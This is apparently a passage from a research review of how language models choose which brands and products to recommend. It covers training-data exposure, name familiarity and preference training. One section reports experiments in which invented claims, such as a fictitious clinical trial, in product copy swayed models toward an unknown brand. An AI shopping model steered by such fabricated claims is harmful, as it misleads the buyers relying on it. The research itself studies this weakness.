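Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. To show this, they would need to correlate the judgments with both mentions and page views. They report how mentions correlate with judgments and with page views, but not how judgments correlate with page views.

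The missing figure can't be worked out from the others. If $r_{JE}$ is the correlation between judgments and exposure, and $r_{WE}$ the correlation between Wikipedia page views and exposure, then the correlation between judgments and page views must lie within

$$r_{JE}\,r_{WE} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JE}^2)(1-r_{WE}^2)}.$$

For products and the larger model, the two known correlations are 0.722 and 0.688. Given these values, the missing correlation, between page views and the model's judgments of products, could be anything from about zero to 0.999.

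The rare entities provide better support for the view. If the model's judgments followed only what page views measure, they would correlate with mentions no better than page views do, apart from chance. Among rare entities, page views correlate with mentions at only about 0.10, but the larger model's judgments reached 0.31. Something in the training text that page views don't capture seems to affect these judgments, and the number of mentions is the obvious candidate.

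Even so, a model does not necessarily recommend the item it judges more popular. Across the 102 models Parikh tested, the recommended brand differed from the named brand in 26 of 42 categories. Mozafari and colleagues also used the post-trained versions of both models, so their results do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

### Shopping advice with and without web search

Monaco and colleagues examined recommendations themselves. They built 80 questions from phrases that people in Italy search for, 20 each on insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. One question was which motorbike liability insurance to choose, and none of them named a brand. They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar ten times with web search and ten times without it. They also repeated this with each of three short buyer descriptions placed before the question. This produced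 19,200 answers, in which 1,176 brands came up often enough to include.

Popular brands appeared more often. The least popular fifth of brands appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, and the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the engine. The correlation between popularity and mentions was positive and statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. But even the strongest correlation, 0.47, leaves most of the variation in how often brands were mentioned unexplained.

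The table gives each engine's slope, which is how many more answers per hundred mention a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another.

| Engine | Web search off | Web search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.89 |

These numbers are small partly because each sector covers very different products. A padel racket maker, for example, isn't relevant to a question about treadmills. The numbers also depend on which brands are included. When the researchers included only brands that the engine in question had mentioned at least five times, the overall slope with search off rose from 0.87 to 1.34.

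Pooling the questions also means that the breadth of a brand's product range could explain the result. Adidas sells running shoes, padel rackets and gym clothes, so it suits several of the sports questions, and a wide range probably attracts more Google searches too. A brand like this could get more mentions than a specialist even if the engines didn't favour it on any single question.

Monaco and colleagues also looked at which brands' official websites the engines cited as sources when search was on. Brands in the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand for the same engine and sector. The pattern was less consistent for citations than for mentions, with popularity and citations significantly correlated in only 8 of the 12 combinations of engine and sector. The exceptions were sport and travel on GPT and Gemini.

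Web search did not weaken the link between popularity and mentions. The overall slope changed by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.07. The researchers had expected search to weaken the link, because an engine with search off can rely only on what it learned in training.

Some changes were larger than that average. On Perplexity, the slope for insurance rose from 0.06 without search to 0.97 with it, because the engine almost never named an insurer without search. Its slope for sport fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini searched in only 44% of the answers where it could, so many of its "search on" answers also came from memory. When it did search, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. But Gemini determines when to search, so the two slopes may reflect different kinds of question.

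An engine may be using its search results even if the slopes are similar with and without search. Web pages may favour popular brands about as much as the training text does, so an engine that took every name from its search results could produce much the same slope.

The search queries are better evidence that the model's memory affects which brands it mentions. GPT writes its first query before it sees any web results, so a brand name in that query must come from the model. In travel, 45% of mentions of the most popular fifth of brands were of brands already named in the first query, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. Searching for a brand by name is likely to return pages about it, so a familiar brand can gain an advantage before the engine reads any pages.

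However, memory cannot be the whole explanation. Between 34% and 39% of the brands GPT mentioned appeared only in its later queries, which it could have based on what it had already found. Two answers to the same question also tended to name more of the same brands when the searches behind them were similar. Monaco and colleagues had predicted otherwise, and consider this result hard to reconcile with brands coming only from memory.

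Describing the buyer weakened the link with popularity. The slope was 0.98 when the question stood alone and 0.80 when the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible. It was 0.85 when the researchers changed only the sentence about price, to say the buyer wanted quality or good value. Changing the buyer's family situation or level of experience gave a slope of 0.89, which was not clearly different from 0.98. The researchers suggest that a description leads the engine to match brands to the buyer's budget and profile instead of listing the best-known options. If so, popularity matters most when users give few details about what they need.

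### How concentrated recommendations are

If models favour whatever their training text repeats, and a few brands dominate that text, those brands should also dominate the models' recommendations. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) presents this prediction alongside two others. Each concerns a force that could affect which brands an answer includes.

| Force | Predicted pattern | Result |
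|---|---|---|
| Frequency in pretraining text | Recommendations are more concentrated than the brands' sizes | Not found in any of five industries |
| Retrieval of web pages | A system that searches agrees less with systems that don't than those systems agree with each other | Found |
| Post-training that rewards helpful, even-handed answers | Recommendations are less concentrated than the brands' sizes | Found in all five industries |

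Żatuchin chose ten brands in each of five industries: business software, consulting, financial technology, e-commerce and health technology. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 250 questions without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered the same questions with web search. Each system answered every question five times in February 2026 and five times in September.

Żatuchin measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which for ten brands runs from 0, when all have equal shares, to 0.9, when one has everything. In business software, the coefficient was 0.81 for the brands' sizes, measured mostly by annual revenue, but only 0.19 for how often the systems named them. In consulting, the figures were 0.45 and 0.23. The systems named HubSpot more often than Salesforce, which had 85% of the ten software brands' combined revenue and more than ten times HubSpot's.

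This result is evidence against the idea that models simply amplify the market leaders, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition. Part of the difference arises because an answer that lists several brands gives each of them a mention, whereas one company can take nearly all the revenue in a market. Even if every answer named the same two brands out of ten, the Gini coefficient of mentions would be 0.8, which is below the figure for the software companies' sizes.

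Averaging over questions hides more of the variation. For 204 of the 250 questions in February, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. Yet in 1,433 of the 2,500 combinations of brand and question, the brand never appeared. The systems had clear favourites, but these changed with the question. This would happen if models learned which names are frequent in each context, as the toy model did when it named one brand for purchases and another for advice.

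Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. A small company that publishes many online guides may have more text about it than a much larger one that sells through a sales team. Żatuchin did not measure any of the three forces and wrote the explanation after seeing the February results. He is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for analysing how AI systems treat brands, although he says the company had no influence on the research.

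Larger brands tended to rank higher in recommendations. Within industries, the rank correlation between size and recommendations was 0.635 in February and 0.616 in September. In February it ranged from 0.42 in consulting to 0.86 in financial technology, and it was clearly above zero only in financial technology and business software. Size therefore helps predict the order of the brands but not how far apart they are in recommendations.

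The agreement between systems is consistent with training text influencing their choices. In February, the two systems without search named the same brand most often for 74% of questions, and each matched Perplexity for about 64%. The pattern was the same in September. Models trained on much the same web text would plausibly learn the same favourites, but similar post-training might also explain the agreement.

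Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models' preferences among news outlets, academic journals and online shops, and found evidence for and against the view that repetition sets the preference. Models with strong preferences tended to rank these sources similarly, which the researchers suggest may come from shared web data. But two models built from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had markedly different preferences after different post-training. Their pretraining was identical, so it cannot explain the difference.

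Context also affected the models' choices. When the researchers attached the names of different shops to similar products, models chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The total number of times "Best Buy" appears in the training text is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference on its own. How often the name appears in each context could explain it, but so could the models having learned what Best Buy is good at selling.

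### Popular for good reason

The main objection to this view is that popular items may be better, or that people may have good reason to discuss them more. A model that learned only which shoes reviewers liked would still recommend brands with many mentions.

A fairly strong correlation can arise in this way without any effect of repetition. Suppose quality correlates at 0.8 with both mentions and a model's recommendations, and nothing else connects mentions to recommendations. The correlation between mentions and recommendations will then be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is about what Żatuchin found between brand size and recommendations.

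Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have more consumer trust and better quality control, and that this kind of study can't separate the effect of a brand's name from the effect of its content. Their results with search off show that the model favours popular brands before it reads any web pages, but not whether it has learned to repeat common names or has picked up the brands' good reputations from what people wrote.

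The objection matters less for the OLMo study because Mozafari and colleagues asked about popularity, not merit. A product's quality would affect those answers mainly by making the product better known. But the study avoids the objection only because it doesn't measure preference, so it cannot settle why a model recommends one product over another.

The study by Chan and colleagues is the most direct answer to the objection among those here. France is smaller than Brazil however often people write about it, and the researchers reduced the bias towards frequent names by changing only the training text. Repetition can therefore make a model's answers less accurate. The study leaves open whether repetition has a lasting effect on recommendations, because the bias was strongest very early in training and concerned facts about countries, people and other entities rather than the merits of products.

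Products that are famous for bad reasons would be a useful test. A phone that catches fire gets many mentions, most of them unfavourable. If the number of mentions sets the preference, models trained after the scandal should recommend the phone more, but if reputation matters more, they should recommend it less. Monaco and colleagues found no unfavourable mentions of brands when they inspected the answers, though they did not analyse sentiment systematically. None of these studies compared notorious brands with admired ones that had equal exposure.

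For most brands, fame and merit rise together, so separating them takes an experiment that adds mentions to the training text.

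## The view that familiarity only breaks ties

On the second view, a model uses a name's familiarity to choose only when the listings are otherwise equal. Repetition in training may have made the name familiar, but any visible difference in price, rating or reviews overrides that familiarity. The model should therefore strongly favor the known brand when the listings match, and the name should stop affecting its choice once a rival is noticeably better. Chu and Hou tested both predictions.

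### One known brand among nine unknown ones

The experiment with identical listings used four product lists, each with one real brand and nine invented ones. The real brand was CeraVe for moisturisers and cleansers, Paula's Choice for exfoliants and EltaMD for sunscreens. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each had to recommend one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin. Half of the prompts were in English and half in Chinese.

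Chu and Hou summarise the results with an incumbent advantage index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{share of trials in which the model recommends the real brand}}{\text{share expected if the model had no preference}}.$$

With ten products, the expected share is 0.1. A brand that won 30 of 100 trials would have an index of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The real brands won all 670 valid trials, so their index was 1/0.1 = 10 for every model, language and type of product.

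Ten is also the highest value the index can take with ten products. If one product were chosen every time from a list of five, the index would be only 5, so values from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

A model can apparently favour a brand that it recognises among the options but would seldom suggest unprompted. Before the experiment, Chu and Hou asked each model for its top five brands in each category. In English, every real brand appeared on every list. In Chinese, EltaMD appeared on at most 20% of the lists, yet it won every Chinese trial.

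The name helps only if the product reaches the model. In a small follow-up, a search program picked the five of ten products whose descriptions best matched the request and passed only those to the model. Fame did not factor into the program's ranking, and the real brand placed 8.5th on average. When all the descriptions were neutral, the real brand never reached the model, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero.

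### How little it takes to beat the known brand

Chu and Hou then matched one real brand against one invented brand and gave each either good or bad specifications. The table shows how often the real brand won.

| | Invented brand has good specifications | Invented brand has bad specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand has good specifications | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Real brand has bad specifications | 3.0% | 96.7% |

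When the invented brand had better specifications, the real one won 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. These few wins may not reflect a preference for the real brand. The invented brand won 4.2% of trials in which it had the worse specifications, so a small share of answers seems to be mistaken in every condition.

To find out how large an advantage the invented brand needed, Chu and Hou improved one specification at a time in four steps. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

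| Size of advantage | Rating | Price | Number of reviews | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Smallest step | 64.3% | 66.8% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Second step | 76.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Third step | 75.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Largest step | 75.1% | 81.5% | 89.0% | 76.6% |

Most of the change comes with the smallest step. Chu and Hou estimated the break-even point, where each brand wins half the time, by drawing a straight line between the first two rows. For ratings, 50% lies (50 − 6.0)/(64.3 − 6.0) = 0.75 of the way along that line. The smallest step was 0.1 stars, so the break-even advantage is 0.075 stars. For price, where the smallest step was 10% lower, the same method gives 7.3% lower. For reviews, where the smallest step was twice as many, it gives 1.6 times as many.

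These figures are more precise than the data allow, because Chu and Hou tested no rating advantage between zero and 0.1 stars. Models that always pick the higher rating would switch at 4.51 stars against 4.50, and models that ignore any gap below 0.09 stars would switch at 4.59, but both kinds could produce the same table. The experiment shows only that the average break-even point lies between zero and 0.1 stars.

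The models behind this average also differ widely. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and only 22% with Claude. Claude chose the better-rated invented brand at most 42.5% of the time at any advantage tested, so it has no break-even point on ratings in that range. Claude's results also account for most of the apparent ceiling in the table, since two models at about 91% and one at 42.5% average 75%.

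Claude's results contradict the strictest form of the tie-breaker view, because Claude regularly chose a known brand over one with a better rating. But it gave up the known brand when the gap in quality was wide enough. In the head-to-head test with good and bad specifications, the three models together chose the worse real brand only 21 times. Even if Claude made all 21 of those choices, it would have chosen the worse product in only about 9% of its trials.

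### The same switch in a simulated shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found similar jumps in response to small differences, using a different set-up. Seventeen models acted as shopping agents, opening two product pages and putting one item in the cart. The items' ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and their prices by at most 50%. In most models, a higher rating raised an item's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points. Among 30 people choosing between the same items, the rise was only 5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

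When the ratings were equal, GPT-5's tendency to choose the cheaper item rose from 24.5 to 75.5 points. Larger gaps had little further effect, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that modest differences are enough to make choices nearly binary. This suggests that models use one cue at a time and move to the next when a cue doesn't distinguish the items. The researchers did not measure how familiar the brands were, so their results support the idea that models switch between cues but don't show that they use the brand name last.

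The switch may also be sharpest when the options are described in a uniform way. Both experiments tested GPT-4o-mini. It chose the better-rated invented skincare brand 92% of the time, but in the simulated shop a higher rating raised an item's chance of being chosen by only 21 percentage points. The shop's pages described different products in different words, so the rating was only one of many differences between items.

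### Cables and batteries

Buyers can't easily judge a skin cream before using it, so a model might have good reason to rely on reputation more for skincare than for other goods. Chu and Hou repeated the test with two products that are easier to compare on paper, USB-C cables (with Anker as the real brand) and AA batteries (with Duracell). The real brand won all 213 valid trials with identical listings. In head-to-head contests where it had no advantage, the invented brand won 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for skincare.

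Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 43.4% of the time against Anker and 67.3% against Duracell. It needed an estimated advantage of 0.13 stars to break even with Anker and 0.07 stars with Duracell. Chu and Hou regard this as consistent with Anker having a stronger presence in training data. However, they did not count mentions of either brand, and the products differ in other ways. For example, a bad cable can damage a phone, which is a reason to trust a known maker regardless of how often its name appears in training data.

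### Claims in the product text

If familiarity matters only when listings look the same, a persuasive sentence might break the tie as effectively as a better rating does. In another experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added marketing copy only to the invented brand. One version described the product as "co-developed with board-certified dermatologists" and cited a clinical trial that never took place. The table shows how often the invented brand then won, compared with about 4% of the time without copy.

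| Type of claim | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Popularity with other users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with costlier products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning of harm without the product | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

The authority claim had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars, a 15.3% discount or 1.9 times as many reviews. Adding claims of a Stanford partnership, a journal publication and an award to the copy raised the invented brand's share to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it to 8.8% with Claude.

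The authority claim became less effective as more brands made it. Chu and Hou again used lists of ten brands, giving the claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands but never to the real one. The models chose the real brand 19.8% of the time when one rival made the claim, 55.0% when three did, 75.4% when six did and 93.8% when all nine did. Chu and Hou explain that a claim shared by many products no longer distinguishes them, so the models return to the familiar name.

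This result fits poorly with the view it is meant to support. In the last condition, all nine rivals had an advantage that the real brand lacked, and a single rival with that advantage had beaten it four times out of five. If familiarity only broke ties, the model should have chosen one of the nine. Perhaps models give less weight to a claim that appears on nearly every product. They might also favour whichever product stands out from the list, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the real brand also won about 96% of evenly matched pairs, where neither product stood out.

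### What the 1.2% measures

In the experiment that varied brand, specifications and list position together, specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, while brand explained 1.2%. This is the most striking result in favour of the tie-breaker view. The table shows the average rank out of ten, where 1 is best.

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
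| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The share of variance a factor explains depends on how widely the experimenters vary each factor. Chu and Hou included some specifications good enough to guarantee first place and others poor enough to guarantee last place or close to it, and at those extremes a name can make almost no difference. If they had tested only medium specifications, specifications would have explained none of the variation, and the real brand would have ranked about four places ahead.

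The mix of brands matters too. When a fraction $p$ of the observations concern real brands, and real and invented brands differ by $d$ places on average, the variance due to brand is

$$p(1-p)d^2.$$

In the table, $d$ is about 1.5. If real brands made up a tenth of the observations, these averages give brand a variance of 0.20 out of a total of about 16, which matches the reported share of 1.2% almost exactly. With equal numbers of real and invented brands, the same behaviour would have given brand a share of about 3%. Neither percentage shows how much a name matters to a shopper, because shoppers rarely choose between a near-perfect product and a terrible one.

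Other studies have used differences closer to those that shoppers meet. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) varied the prices, ratings and review counts of eight products by amounts large enough to affect a choice but small enough to leave the range of products much as it was. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used 179 real New York hotels and drew each price from the hotel's own listed range. Five of the 28 models tested nearly always took the first option. Of the other 23, 11 preferred each of five large chains (Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Hyatt and Wyndham) to independent hotels with comparable prices, stars and reviews, and seven did when Kireyev also accounted for neighbourhood.

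The largest remaining preference was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham, at 1.23 in log-odds. The model would choose Wyndham over an otherwise equal hotel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.23})$, or 77%. Combined with the model's price sensitivity, which Kireyev estimated separately, this suggests that an independent hotel would have to be about 16% cheaper to be chosen as often. The estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a hotel's name stops mattering as soon as prices differ.

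An alternative to the strict tie-breaker view is that a name has a modest, fixed weight:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{known})}{P(\text{unknown})} = b + v,$$

where $b$ is the value of the name and $v$ the known product's lead on everything else, which is negative when the rival is better. If $b = 1.23$ and $v = 0$, the known product wins 77% of the time. If $v = -5$, it wins 2% of the time with the name's help and 0.7% without it. A fixed weight therefore looks like a tie-breaker whenever the other differences are large. The two can be told apart only by small differences, the range that Chu and Hou left untested. Kireyev's estimates can't decide the matter either, since the method assumes a fixed weight from the start.

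### Real pages under invented names

Monaco and colleagues gave the tie-breaker view a harder test in their second study, which used five real products with different features. Four models without web search ranked pages from five brands' official websites for each of 24 shopping questions. One page, the target, had either its real names or invented ones.

The target's average rank was 3.21 under its true brand and product name and 3.65 under an invented brand, a loss of 0.44 places. Position had a smaller effect, as the target ranked 0.27 places better when it came first in the prompt than when it came last. The loss from the invented brand ranged from 0.24 places with DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.57 with GPT-5.5, and from 0.26 for sport to 0.68 for fashion and beauty. A few questions had much larger effects than the rest, but the average loss stayed between 0.39 and 0.49 when any one of them was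 left out.

Under the strictest form of the tie-breaker view, the name should not have mattered here, because the pages described different products. But the differences were hard to compare. The researchers had removed customer reviews, so the models could not simply compare 4.6 stars with 4.5, and insurance policies with different cover are harder to rank. The researchers had also chosen targets that the models ranked near the middle, where a small advantage can change the order. If a near-tie includes any choice without a clear winner, the name could affect many ordinary purchases.

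### Why claims worked and rewriting did not

Monaco and colleagues also tested whether better writing could make up for an unknown name. GPT-5.5 rewrote each target page in three ways: with headings and the decisive information first, in smoother prose, and in a more authoritative tone. A second model checked that no fact was added or lost. The rewritten pages gained 0.02 places on average, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.049, and the gain was just as small under the invented brand.

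This result and the skincare experiment's can both be true, even though a few authoritative sentences in that experiment raised an unknown brand's share of wins from about 4% to 73%. Those sentences added new information, such as a clinical trial that, if real, would be evidence that the cream works. The rewrites in an authoritative tone changed only the wording and could not add a trial, a guarantee or even a number.

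Not every new fact helps. "Limited batches of 500 units" is not evidence of a moisturiser's quality, and with that claim the invented brand won only 11.6% of trials. Together, the experiments suggest that models respond strongly to stated evidence of quality, less strongly to a known name and hardly at all to style. This ordering is tentative because the two teams used different products and mostly different models, and neither tested both an added claim and a plain rewrite on the same page.

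### Known brands and better-known brands

Both experiments compare real names with invented ones, so neither can separate the effect of repetition from that of reputation. Chu and Hou acknowledge this about their own experiment. Monaco and colleagues came closer by also putting the names of two other real brands on the target page, one well known and one less so. The table shows how much higher the page ranked under each real name than under an invented one.

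| Names on the page | Places gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand, true product | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand, invented product | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Better-known brand, invented product | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| Less-known brand, invented product | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

About a third of the true brand's advantage came from the product name. Most of that third came from pages that the models could often identify even with the names removed, so it may reflect knowledge of particular products.

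The last two rows bear most directly on exposure. On average, the better-known brand had about 240 times as many Google searches in Italy as the less-known one, yet the page ranked only 0.05 places higher under that brand, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.22. On the 15 questions where both brands sold a suitable product of their own, the researchers used those products' real names and again found no clear difference. Being known at all seems to matter more than being very well known, as one would expect if a model only needs to recognise a name. This fits less well with the view that preference keeps rising with repetition, and it weakens the suggestion that Anker beat more rivals than Duracell because it appeared more often in training data.

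The interval includes a difference half as large as the true brand's advantage, so popularity could still have a moderate effect. Google searches are also only a stand-in for mentions in training text, and the less-known brands were not obscure. For the page about running shoes, the better-known brand was Nike and the less-known one was Mizuno. A model that recognises Mizuno has probably learned that the company makes running shoes, whereas Kervino, the invented name for the same page, gives it no such information.

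## The view that later training decides the pick

When someone wants running shoes, language models recommend Brooks rather than Nike. Parikh attributes this mainly to preference training, in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Name recognition cannot explain the choice, because the models know both brands well. Total exposure cannot explain it either if, as seems likely, Nike is mentioned far more often in the training data.

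### From naming a brand to picking one

Parikh asked 102 models four questions in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three questions asked for a single brand, using the verbs "name", "choose" and "recommend". The fourth let the model recommend brands freely and then asked which one it would pick.

| What the model had to do | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the most common brand differs from the one models name |
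|---|---|---|
| Name one brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose one brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend one brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend freely, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

When the question changes, the models mostly switch to the same new brand. They go from Chrome to Firefox, from Google to DuckDuckGo and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Most of the new brands are smaller and have a specialist following, though a few are premium brands, such as Hermès, which replaces Chanel.

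The market leader remains on most models' lists, but being the brand a model usually names gave little advantage in the final pick. In the fourth question, that brand appeared in 83% of the model's recommendations and came first in 60% of the lists that included it. The model picked it from 37% of those lists, compared with the 30% expected from a random draw.

AI companies' interest in their own products does not explain the pattern. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. The most common pick also differed from the most common named brand in at least 55% of categories for every company with three or more models in the study.

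### The stage at which the pick moves

To find out when the change happens, Parikh tested saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training (pretraining, SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning). For the 26 categories where the pick differs from the named brand, he gave every copy the same list of three brands and compared the probabilities of the pick and the named brand.

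SFT lowered the picked brand's share in two models and raised it in one, by six percentage points or fewer in each case. DPO raised it in all three, and reinforcement learning barely changed it. Parikh then repeated the test with lists the models had written after SFT. The table shows how many points the picked brand gained at DPO, with 90% intervals for the fixed lists.

| Model | Fixed lists, by probability | Own lists, by probability | Own lists, by sampled answers |
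|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +24 (16 to 33) | +14 | +2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +11 (6 to 16) | +9 | +11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +16 (7 to 25) | +14 | +15 |

The exception is OLMo 3 7B's sampled answers, which named the picked brand 34% of the time after SFT, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. Most of the change a user would notice therefore came at the last stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, direct recommendations without a list had already begun to shift at SFT. DPO has the most consistent effect across these measures, but other stages matter too.

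The picked brand was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories. DPO therefore seldom favoured the second choice, although it might have done so automatically by concentrating probability on answers that were already likely. Across all 42 categories, DPO had a slight tendency to raise brands that the base model was less likely to name. The correlations were between −0.14 and −0.23, which account for only 2% to 5% of the variation.

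### Preference data with almost no brands

Parikh searched the DPO data for pairs in which the better answer recommends Brooks and the worse one recommends Nike, and found almost none. Many such pairs would have been the simplest explanation for the model's pick. In 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, the better answer led with the picked brand three times and the worse answer did so once. The market leader came first in five better answers and five worse ones.

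The SFT data, if anything, favoured the market leaders. OLMo 3's example answers led with the market leader 43 times and with the brand the model picks eight times. A model that copied those proportions would have moved towards market leaders such as Nike.

DPO also changed choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave ketchup a probability of 72% and pesto 5%. Pesto rose to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup ended at 6%. Parikh found smaller shifts of this kind across 23 everyday categories in all three models. DPO therefore seems to teach models something general about which answers are better, which they apply to brands and other items.

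### How a slight preference grows

The mathematics of DPO shows how a judge's slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they recommend brand A or brand B, and the judge prefers B in a fraction $q$ of comparisons. In its standard form, DPO fits the model's probabilities $\pi$ so that

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}\right]\right),$$

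where $\pi_0$ is the probability before DPO, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model starts out nine times as likely to recommend A, as in the toy corpus, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting.

| How often the judge prefers B | Probability of B after DPO |
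|---|---|
| 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 87% |

These are ideal results, and real training may stop well short of them. In them, the lead from earlier training still multiplies the final odds. But a judge who prefers the rarer brand only six times in ten can overturn a nine-to-one lead, and one who slightly prefers the common brand can make the model almost never pick the rarer one.

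The calculation assumes that the training data include comparisons of A with B. Parikh's data include almost none, so the models must have generalised from comparisons of other answers, and the formula cannot predict how they will generalise.

### Where the preference might come from

Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judge which answers are better. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the preferred one in each pair. If Tulu picked up GPT-4o's brand preferences this way, DPO should have moved it towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends.

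To test this, Parikh took the categories in which GPT-4o's recommendation differed from the Tulu base model's favourite and asked the model from each training stage to choose between the two brands. DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. He had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that rated the data. GPT-4o probably shares many recommendations with other assistants, so a general shift towards the brands that assistants commonly favour would produce a similar result.

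OLMo 3 fits the explanation less well. Half of its pairs were made without a judge, by counting an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. Parikh checked whether DPO had moved the OLMo models towards Qwen's favourite brands and found changes of −4 and +3 points, neither clearly different from zero. Yet OLMo 3 7B had the largest DPO shift of the three models on the fixed lists.

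Judge models have preferences that could affect the data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, though GPT-4's preference is typically stronger. Unlike people, GPT-4 also prefers emojis and hyperlinks. A direct test for brands would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, with each copy's pairs labelled by a judge that prefers different brands. Parikh compared existing models and did not run such an experiment.

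Sometimes the later training text contains the favoured item. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This case supports the view that later training matters, but repetition may still be the cause, since the pattern appeared thousands of times in that data.

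### What pretraining still supplies

Base models already lean towards the recommended brand when a sentence reads as advice, as with Firefox. How often brands appear in advice text may therefore determine the candidates and give some of them an early advantage, even if DPO later determines which one the model picks.

Pretraining has a larger role in a related experiment. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and found that 95% of the trees named were "oak" and 95% of the tools were "hammer". The models' answers converged most during SFT. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at SFT and reached 58% after DPO.

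Some of that rise came from the models learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh compared the probabilities the base models gave about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not increase that share. So for simple naming, post-training mainly makes an existing preference appear in the model's answers.

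That preference does not closely follow word frequency. Among the answers the models gave, the favourite was the most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in general text, but only 4 of 828 vegetable answers were "potato", while 92% were "carrot". If models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would average 12% of answers instead of 63%. Parikh concludes that frequency makes some answers more available and that something else selects among them. However, he used general word counts, so the selection could still reflect how often "carrot" appears as an example of a vegetable.

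Later training can also introduce a favourite and then weaken it. When asked to pick any word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%, although the word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. DPO reduced the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

### Signs that preference training favours the familiar

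Most of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested overvalue frequent words, whether the question is about the greatest, the best or the worst thing ever. This is evidence against the idea that preference training always favours less obvious answers, since reward models should then give those answers higher scores. Because positive words are also more common in English, the researchers repeated the analysis with a control for how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

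| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

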